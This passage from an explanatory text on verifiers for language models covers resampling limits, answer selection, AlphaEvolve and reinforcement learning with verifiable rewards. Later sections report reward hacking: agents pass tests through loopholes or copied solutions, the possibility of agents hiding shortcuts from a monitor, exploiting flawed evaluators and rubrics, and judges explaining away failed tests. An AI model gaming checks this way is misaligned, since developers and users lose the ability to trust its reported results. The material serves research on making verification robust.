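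These models answered without reasoning first. On the word lists, reasoning cut the difference between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.08 to 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. On test suites, it cut the difference from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude but didn't help GPT-5.1.

Chen and colleagues found two ways to make the suites more usable. The first was to discard every suite that rejected a program known to be correct. This cut false rejections by the 72B model's suites from 58 to 1 per cent, but left only 39 per cent of the suites. The second was to run the correct program and replace any wrong expected outputs with its results, which raised the usable share of the 14B model's suites from 21 to 69 per cent. Both methods need a correct program, which for a new task is usually what the developer is trying to get.

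### What the measured gap leaves out

The gap does not account for how long the verifier takes. In the Qwen-2 table, the largest gap came from a 72B model judging the answers of a 0.5B model. The larger model does roughly 144 times as much computation per word, so it may make more sense to have it answer the questions itself. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the largest verifier may not give the best results for the computation it uses, but they do not identify which combination of generator and verifier does.

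The measured gap also excludes the time people spend checking. In the earlier example, where a person checked every AI-drafted report and 70 per cent of the drafts were right, the average total was 67.4 minutes per report. If an automatic verifier with a gap of 10 points filtered the drafts first, 80 per cent of those reaching the person would be right, and the average would fall to 50.6 minutes. The person would still spend 15 minutes checking each report. If the errors the automatic verifier misses are also harder for people to see, most of the saving could disappear; if the person missed 35 per cent of them instead of 20, the average would be 66.8 minutes.

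## What does a verifier add when a model can try many times?

A language model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will probably solve it at least once in 20. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k = 20 attempts is correct is 88 per cent. A model's coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

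The average success rate on a set of problems isn't enough to work out coverage, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success on half the problems and no chance on the other half. The average success rate is 10 per cent, but 20 attempts per problem cover only 49 per cent of the problems, and more attempts can't raise coverage above 50 per cent.

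In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage kept rising with the number of attempts on all five sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from GitHub projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt per problem and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. If the model had had a 15.9 per cent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so many problems must have been far harder for it than the average.

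Several attempts by a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt by an expensive model. With the same supporting software, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems in at least one of five attempts, for about $11 in total. GPT-4o solved 24 per cent with one attempt per problem, for $39. But the small Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem.

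### Choosing among the attempts

In the first example, 20 attempts contain on average two correct answers and 18 wrong ones, and somebody has to find a correct one. Majority voting needs no verifier because it picks the most common final answer. It works if the wrong answers are scattered. With many attempts, a correct answer that appears in 10 per cent of them usually wins if no other answer appears in more than 5 per cent. But if one wrong answer appears in 15 per cent, more attempts make that answer more likely to win. Voting is also hard to use for programs, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

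Best-of-N generates N candidates and keeps the one the verifier scores highest, as Cobbe and colleagues did with 100 solutions. It can find a correct answer that only one attempt reached, if the verifier scores that answer highest. Resampling makes one attempt at a time and stops when the verifier accepts one. It needs only a yes or no from the verifier, and it uses few attempts on easy problems.

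Brown and colleagues found that higher coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, was of little use without a good way to choose among the answers. On problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.44 per cent with 10,000. They tried choosing answers by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly with any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

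Correct answers that a model reached by luck would be hard for any verifier to recognise. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems. The reasoning was sound in more than 90 per cent of cases, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a better verifier could have used it to recognise correct answers.

Voting and scoring can also be combined. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a model to judge mathematics solutions and had it judge each of N solutions M times. Their rule picks the answer a with the highest value of

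r(a) − α ln(NM) / (n(a)M + 1),

where r(a) is the share of favourable verdicts on solutions that reached a, n(a) is the number of those solutions, and α is a constant that the researchers choose. The second term is a penalty for answers that few solutions reached. Take 16 solutions with 16 verdicts each and α = 1. An answer that one solution reached, with all 16 verdicts in its favour, gets 0.67. An answer that ten solutions reached, with 75 per cent of verdicts in its favour, gets 0.72 and wins. A very large α turns the rule into majority voting, while α = 0 leaves only the verifier's opinion.

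With this rule, a model that had solved 54.2 per cent of the problems in a 2025 competition with one attempt solved 70 per cent using 16 times the computation, and 83.3 per cent using even more.

### The ceiling on resampling

A verifier that makes mistakes limits what resampling can achieve. Let t be the probability that it accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. A rejection just leads to another attempt with the same chances. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

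pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, k. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. The table gives the ceiling for several cases and the average number of attempts until the verifier accepts an answer.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accepted answers that are right | Average attempts |
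|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8% | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 91% | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 48% | 53 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 83% | 18.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 11.1 |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds before checking, p / (1 − p), multiplied by t / f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, acceptance multiplies the odds by nine. That turns 1 to 9 into even odds, but 1 to 99 only into 1 to 11. As in the babysitting example, false acceptances matter more than false rejections: in the first row of the table, accepting every right answer would raise the ceiling only from 50 to 53 per cent, while halving f would raise it to 67. (Subtracting p from the ceiling gives Song and colleagues' measured gap for a single question.)

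Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much more thorough tests as the ground truth. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

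Models that were weaker on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For some models, this share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The formula predicts this pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, because a weaker model has a lower p.

Stroebl and colleagues' measurements for Llama 3.1 8B also show why extra attempts can do harm. For this model, 58 per cent of the HumanEval tasks were easy and the rest were hard. It solved the easy tasks 87 per cent of the time and the hard ones 13 per cent of the time. A quarter of its wrong programs passed the original tests, and the researchers assumed that every correct program did. The formula then gives a ceiling on accuracy of 96 per cent for easy tasks and 37 per cent for hard ones.

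A single rejection lowers the chance that a task is easy from 58 to 17 per cent. Suppose a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and there is no penalty for making more attempts. A second attempt still raises the expected score, but a third lowers it, because after two rejections the task is almost certainly hard and the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong than right.

When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If errors did enough harm, it was best not to use the model at all. If they did little harm, some models, such as Code Llama, gained from many more attempts.

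The losses came mainly from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling. Those tests would also have to accept correct programs reliably, as was assumed for HumanEval. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 competitive programming problems had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 per cent of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. Over 250 attempts, a wrong program has many chances to pass such tests by luck, although leaving out these problems gave similar results.

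As the number of candidates grows, best-of-N accuracy can fall as well as level off. Cobbe and colleagues saw this beyond 400 solutions, and Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, reproduced it with short programs built from six arithmetic operations. A program's true score was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. Choosing programs by running them raised the average true score from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. The researchers also trained a verifier that saw only surface features, such as which operations stood next to each other. The average true score of its choices peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048. In an experiment with many more possible programs, the scores levelled off instead of collapsing. These tasks are small and artificial, but they show that selection alone can exploit a verifier's mistakes,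 even when nothing has been trained against the verifier or is trying to deceive it.

### Combining weak verifiers

A second verifier raises the ceiling on accuracy if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but adds nothing if it makes exactly the same mistakes. Suppose two independent verifiers each accept 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If both must accept an answer, acceptance multiplies the odds that it is right by 81. When 10 per cent of the model's answers are right, adding the second verifier raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 50 to 90 per cent.

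*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 33 reward models and language models acting as judges. Averaging all their scores works badly because some are much more accurate than others. A researcher with tens of thousands of labelled answers could measure each model's accuracy and weight its score accordingly. The team's system, Weaver, estimates the accuracies with almost no labels.

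Weaver first turns each verifier's score into a yes or no and discards the least useful verifiers. It then measures how often the rest agree. Suppose half the answers are right, and two verifiers each accept 90 per cent of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10 per cent of wrong ones (f = 0.1). If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82 per cent of answers, but each agrees only 50 per cent of the time with a verifier that guesses at random. Weaver searches for the values of t and f that best fit the agreement rates across all pairs. It needs labels for only about 1 per cent of the questions, mainly to estimate what share of answers is right. Finally, it uses the votes to estimate the probability that each answer is correct and picks the answer with the highest probability.

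Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, gave 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. On average, its first answer was right 68.4 per cent of the time. Majority voting raised this to 72.2 per cent and Weaver raised it to 87.7 per cent, slightly above the 86.7 per cent of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Coverage was 91.9 per cent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the 4.2-point difference between Weaver's score and coverage the generation-verification gap. A better verifier narrows this gap but widens the one Song and colleagues measure.

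Coverage is a generous standard here because some of the question sets are multiple-choice. A hundred random guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly include the right answer, and a verifier that picks it out has more or less answered the question itself. Part of Weaver's improvement may therefore come from 33 other models having knowledge that Llama lacked.

The method also assumes that verifiers make independent mistakes. If several share a blind spot, they agree on the same wrong answers, and Weaver overrates those verifiers. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which the team attributes partly to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble with a very hard set of mathematics problems on which few attempts were correct. The ceiling formula would predict this, because p was low.

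Running dozens of large models on 100 answers takes far more computation than voting. The team therefore trained a small, 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts. The small model kept 98.7 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97 per cent. The team tested it on new questions from the same sets it was trained on, so a firm with a new kind of task might have to run the full system first.

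### Where should an agent spend its checks?

A coding agent takes dozens of steps on each task, such as opening files, editing them and running tests. A verifier can compare several finished attempts, but by then the firm has paid for all of them. It can also compare possible next steps before the agent takes one, which may prevent many wasted steps.

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) first tried this with the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, another set of real GitHub problems. When the model generated five possible actions at every step and chose one, it solved 76.0 per cent of the tasks at 2.32 times the cost of working without verification. When it did so only as it was finishing its work, in 4 per cent of the steps, it solved 76.6 per cent at 1.29 times the cost. With checks at every fifth step, it solved 75.0 per cent at 1.39 times the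 cost. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in success are much less reliable than the differences in cost.

The team then trained a small model to determine when to check. It scores the agent's proposed action. The agent generates alternatives only if that score is low, and the small model scores those too. The table compares this with other ways of using a verifier.

| Strategy with MiniMax-M2.7 | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
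|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verification | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| Three full attempts, MiniMax chooses one | 75.85% | 3.50 |
| Three full attempts, perfect choice | 82.20% | 3.00 |
| Alternatives at every step, MiniMax chooses | 75.27% | 3.35 |
| Alternatives at every step, untrained small model chooses | 76.40% | 2.26 |
| Alternatives at 3.43% of steps, trained small model chooses | 77.20% | 1.09 |

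With the last strategy, the model solved about nine more tasks out of 500 than it did without verification. The gain is small, given that results without verification varied by more than a percentage point between runs, but a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount. The cost figures exclude the small verifier because it runs on local hardware. An untrained version of that verifier, also checking only selected steps, reached 76.93 per cent at 1.20 times the cost, so most of the benefit came from checking selectively.

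Choosing perfectly among three attempts would have solved 82.2 per cent of the tasks, which is the coverage for three attempts. MiniMax's own choices achieved almost none of that possible gain, although the firm would have paid for every attempt. Zou and colleagues suggest using a cheap model to find the important steps and a stronger one to choose between actions at those steps. In a test on 202 of the tasks, this combination solved slightly more than the small model did alone.

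### Evolutionary search with an automatic evaluator

Resampling discards rejected attempts, although a nearly correct program may be a good starting point for the next one. Evolutionary search builds on the best attempts so far. AlphaEvolve, the Google system behind Wei's hexagon example, works as follows:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple first program and an evaluator. The evaluator is ordinary code that runs a candidate program and gives it a numerical score.
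2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the best-scoring programs and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes modified versions of these programs.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new version within a time limit.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the programs with their scores and returns to step 2.

The kissing number problem shows what an evaluator computes. The goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. An evaluator can measure the distance between every pair of centres, reject any arrangement with an overlap and count the spheres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system of that name found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, more than anyone had found before. Checking it takes about 175,000 distance measurements, which is trivial for a computer. The check proves that 593 spheres fit but doesn't show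 whether more could.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. One of its programs for assigning work to Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Another made an important calculation in training the Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent.

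Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and published the failures too. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in a handful. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team took a day or two, even though they weren't experts in many of the fields.

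For most of these problems, the evolving programs searched for a solution instead of constructing one directly. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. One slow call to a language model could set off a fast search through millions of candidates. This makes good use of an evaluator that needs little compute, because the more compute-intensive model only has to write the search method.

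Several other groups have built open-source systems of this kind. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, lists uses outside mathematics, including a 30 per cent reduction in one kind of error in reading DNA and delivery routes that are 10.4 per cent more efficient. In both cases a computer can score a proposal. The list contains only successes, so it can't show how often the method works.

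Writing the evaluator can take much more work than running it. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing early results.

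How the verifier scores attempts also matters. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that each one touches all the others. Counting the pairs that touch would give the same score to an arrangement that nearly works and one that is far off. Georgiev and colleagues got better and faster results with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, because small improvements then changed the score.

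AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in its evaluators. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the evaluator checks its value at 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero only between those points passes. If such dips improve the score, the program that produced the function outscores programs that meet the requirement, and the language model receives it as an example to build on. New programs based on it may then produce functions that dip further.

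In plain resampling, the false acceptance rate f stays the same however many attempts the model makes. In evolutionary search, each program that exploits a flaw makes more such programs likely, so even a very rare error can dominate the results. One precaution is to apply a slower, stricter check to the winners. For the function, this could be a proof that it is never negative. When AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a Google chip, the new circuit had to pass a separate check that it still did the same job.

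An evaluator can also be accurate on every case it tests without proving the general claim. Georgiev and colleagues looked for constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers, but the evaluator could test only some of those primes. For one three-dimensional construction, other AI systems wrote a proof and converted it into a form that the proof assistant Lean could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult to convert, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

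## How does reinforcement learning use a separate verifier?

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores to change the generator, so that it succeeds more often on the first attempt. By contrast, sampling many answers and picking one leaves the generator unchanged, so the next problem of the same kind needs as many attempts. Researchers call a training score a verifiable reward if it comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a test suite.

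### One training step

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times, and two of the answers match the answer key. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The training software then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation.

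Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make each piece of text in the correct answers a little more likely in its context, and each piece in the wrong answers a little less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage, and a cap limits how much one step can change.

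The verifier returns only one number per answer, which doesn't show which line of a wrong answer contained the mistake. Training therefore also makes sound lines in wrong answers less likely, and faulty lines in answers that happened to end correctly more likely. Over many questions these errors mostly average out, because sound lines appear more often in correct answers.

This way of calculating the advantage comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which named the method group relative policy optimisation. An older method trained a second model to predict the expected reward, whereas this one compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend on a convention. Some programs divide by seven instead of eight when calculating the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54 in the example.

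| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a strong effect on training. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often. For example, a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 92 per cent of the time.

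*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards such questions and keeps sampling others until it has a full batch. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), this change improved the system's accuracy more than any of its other three changes. But the discarded questions include most of the hardest ones, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes giving the model more attempts at those instead. With 64 attempts, the model in the example would have a 47 per cent chance of solving its problem at least once.

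### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the landmark public paper on this kind of training, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. One of them, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. For one reward, a simple program compared the model's mathematics answers with the answer key, and test suites checked its code. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

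On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Majority voting raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it went back over its steps more often, although nobody had shown it how to do this.

The training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 44 working years to check them. Checking them against an answer key costs almost nothing and is also consistent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on such training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible. It adds that automatic checks are hard to game only when they measure the goal itself.

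R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek's check did not penalize either problem because neither affected the final answer. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced accuracy. DeepSeek also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against them could lead the model to exploit their mistakes. It avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code for the same reason.

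The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names verifiable rewards as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Fine-tuning with these rewards is now common, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers have since extended the method from short answers to software repair by agents and to tasks that no program can grade.

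### Why not simply imitate good answers?

A developer who has examples of good answers could train the generator to imitate them directly. Using a verifier instead seems roundabout, especially if it learns from the same examples. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using human preferences between pairs of summaries. The first trains the generator directly to make the preferred summaries more likely. The second trains a reward model on the same preferences, then trains the generator using the reward model's rankings of new summaries the generator writes. The second approach can't add any information about what people prefer, because the reward model is trained only on those same preferences.

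In theory, the two routes can produce the same generator. Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B three times out of four. The standard statistical model of preferences then gives A a reward ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than B's. If training also favours variety, the best generator writes each summary with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward, so it writes A three times as often as B. Training the generator directly on the preferences gives the same ratio.

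Swamy and colleagues proved that a separate verifier brings no benefit, however much data there is, if training finds the exact optimum and the reward models and generators can represent the same set of reward functions.

In practice, using a separate reward model did help. The team trained small Pythia models to summarise posts, either directly from preferences or through a reward model, and used the same training method for both so that only the training data differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with the reward model. Training through the reward model even improved a generator that had already learned directly from the same preferences.

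The team then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, though it should have helped more if the extra summaries had worked by making the search easier. Reward models also kept their advantage with a narrow set of examples, where it should have disappeared if they did better only because they can learn from more varied data.

The remaining explanation is that a good verifier can be simpler than a good generator. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a generator has to choose the right direction at every point. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The reward model therefore learns a simple standard, and reinforcement learning only has to search among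 generators that do well by that standard. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the generator chose among summaries about as well as reward models of the generator's size.

If this is right, the benefit should shrink when generating becomes as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for summaries of only two words, and the benefit fell to about one percentage point at most. They also made judging as hard as generating by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. To calculate this score, a verifier needs enough information about the human summary to reproduce it. Here the reward model brought no improvement, although a further round of direct training still brought a little.

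Both results fit the hypothesis, but each change affected more than the size of the gap. Two-word summaries can't differ as much in quality. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict what a person had written about an unseen post, and it may have predicted badly. The experiments also used learned reward models and only one kind of task.

Verifiable rewards have a further advantage that the theorem leaves out, because an answer key or a test suite isn't learned from the generator's examples and each check can therefore add information that the examples lack. Verifiable rewards also allow training on problems with a known final answer but no written solution.

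### When the generator learns to fool the verifier

Reward hacking means scoring well with the verifier without doing the intended task. Training reinforces false acceptances, and under the advantage formula it does so most strongly when few attempts at a problem pass. If a problem is too hard for the model but one of its eight attempts passes through a loophole in the tests, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, more than a correct answer gets on a problem that the model solves twice in eight attempts. A loophole may also work on many problems, so training can reinforce it repeatedly, whereas a correct solution to one problem may not help with the next.

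False rejections also harm training. If the verifier rejects the only correct answer in a group, the model learns nothing from that group. If it rejects one of three correct answers, training makes that answer less likely.

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists three requirements for a verifier used in training. It must be scalable, meaning cheap enough to run on huge numbers of outputs; faithful, meaning that it measures what the user wants; and robust, meaning that its judgements stay accurate when a stronger generator is trained to score well. Test suites are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge is scalable and can assess much more, but a generator can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Human experts do well on faithfulness and robustness, but nobody can hire enough of them to check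 millions of outputs.

The team tried four reward designs for different kinds of programming work.

| Task | Verifier | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing existing software | Test suites, with a filter for bad tasks and a monitor of the agent's behaviour | Tests passed without a flagged shortcut: 60.53% of tasks, up from 40.22% |
| Building web pages | A judge that sees recordings of the page in use | Score in a human evaluation: 84, up from 78 |
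| Engineers' everyday requests | The engineers' reactions in later messages | Score on an internal benchmark: 28.1%, against 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Writing a whole program from a description | An agent that inspects and tests the program | Score after training on selected examples: 23.52, against 21.61 with as many random ones |

For software repair, the team built tasks from real changes on GitHub and kept a test suite only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Some task descriptions were still too vague to follow, and some tests checked for things the description never mentioned, so the team used a language model to screen tasks for both problems. Flawed tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved, so a problem can look hard only because its tests are wrong.

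An agent could still pass the tests without working out the repair itself. Some agents looked for an existing solution, and those that found one passed more often than average. The team therefore added a monitor that examined each agent's actions and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. During training, another AI system reviewed samples of the agents' work for new shortcuts, which the team added to the monitor's list.

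Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share they passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The paper's introduction attributes these changes to both the filter and the monitor, but the figures come from a comparison that varied only the monitor.

The same monitor also decided which passes counted as clean, so an agent that learned to hide its shortcuts from the monitor would improve both figures. However, the total pass rate was 68.8 per cent without the monitor and 61.1 per cent with it. If the agents had only learned to disguise their shortcuts, the total should have stayed about the same, so the fall suggests that they gave up at least some of them. A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the worse model. The true rate of hacking could still be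 well above 0.56 per cent, because a pass that uses a shortcut missing from the monitor's list counts as clean.

The web-page experiments had a similar problem. When the judge saw only the code and fixed screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then had software click through each page in a browser and gave the judge recordings of what happened. This removed the incentive to pad the code.

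Users' reactions are the closest measure of what users want, but they skew negative. In more than half a million exchanges with a coding assistant, 20 per cent of the reactions were negative and only 3.5 per cent positive, because satisfied engineers mostly just moved on to the next request.

### Is checking becoming the harder part?

The most relevant evidence for the Qwen team's claim that the old asymmetry is reversing comes from its tests of agents as judges of whole programs. The team gave each agent up to four programs for the same task and compared its choices with the results of the original test suites. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the program that passed the most tests in 70.4 per cent of cases, and the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did so in 54.5 per cent. Some judges read the code without running it. Others repaired the code before judging it, or explained away failed tests.

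These judges are unreliable, but they do better than chance, which would be about 25 per cent with four programs. When Claude chose wrongly, its choice often scored close to the best one available. On average, its choice scored about 5 percentage points below the best.

The larger problem with the claim is that producing a complex candidate has become easy, but producing a correct one has not. Even with the monitor, agents passed the tests without a flagged shortcut on only about 61 per cent of the repair tasks. Wrong programs were always quick to produce, so to show a reversal, the team would have to compare the work of producing a correct program with the work of recognising one on the same tasks, which they didn't do. They also cite Rice's theorem, but it was just as true when models could barely program, so it can't explain a change.

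The evidence supports the narrower claim that a verifier good enough for a weak generator may not be good enough for a strong one. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of clean passes fell sharply. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve and that developers must keep improving the verifier along with the generator. This advice is sound where the check covers only part of the goal, but it doesn't apply to a sudoku checker, or to a program that checks formal proofs when the statement being proved is the right one.

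### Rewards for work that no program can mark

Many tasks people give language models have no reference answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the ground truth drops sharply as soon as a reward can't be checked mechanically. One would expect this from Wei's verifier's law, but developers still want to train models on such tasks.

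Many verifiers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A criterion for health advice might be whether the answer lists all the side effects of any treatment it suggests. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, a judge model scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. With four equally weighted criteria, scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would give a reward of 0.625. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use such criteria, though they often document the criteria only in part.

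A fixed rubric is easy to exploit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* trained a small Qwen model to write stories, using a fixed rubric as the reward. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not get steadily better when compared with the original model's. Training on a single criterion, such as a coherent plot, showed why. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

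The researchers therefore introduced one new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. They also replaced marks with comparisons. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and an unchanged copy of the original model compares every pair. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The stories therefore can't all earn the maximum reward, and winning a comparison gets harder as the stories improve.

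Professional annotators preferred the new model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, the new model beat the original in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, while a model trained on a fixed rubric did so in 57.5 per cent. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the method improved the original model's score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the fixed rubric. Most of the gain over the fixed rubric came from introducing the criteria gradually, since a version that did so but used marks instead of comparisons produced a 13.4 per cent improvement. Rubrics written separately for each question produced a 13.5 per cent improvement.

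The human annotators didn't compare the new method with the fixed rubric, so the evidence for that difference in story writing comes from AI judges. Their results were mixed. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the new stories in 59 per cent of comparisons but scored them slightly lower than the original ones on an absolute scale. The method also takes a lot of checking. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per question.

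A model that judges its own answers during training can raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. Keeping the judge unchanged avoids this problem. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) instead counters it by also training the model to judge examples with known labels and penalising it when it approves answers that fail.

### Training the verifier

An answer key can show that a solution is wrong, but not where it went wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier to find the mistake. They relied on the fact that a model which can't find a mistake by itself often can when shown a correct solution, because it only has to compare the two solutions.

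Their method uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the problem, a faulty attempt and the reference solution, and describes the errors. The student receives only the problem and the attempt, and learns to produce the teacher's feedback. After training, the student serves as the verifier and can check solutions to new problems without a reference solution. A generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or describes the errors, and the generator tries again if needed, for up to 20 rounds.

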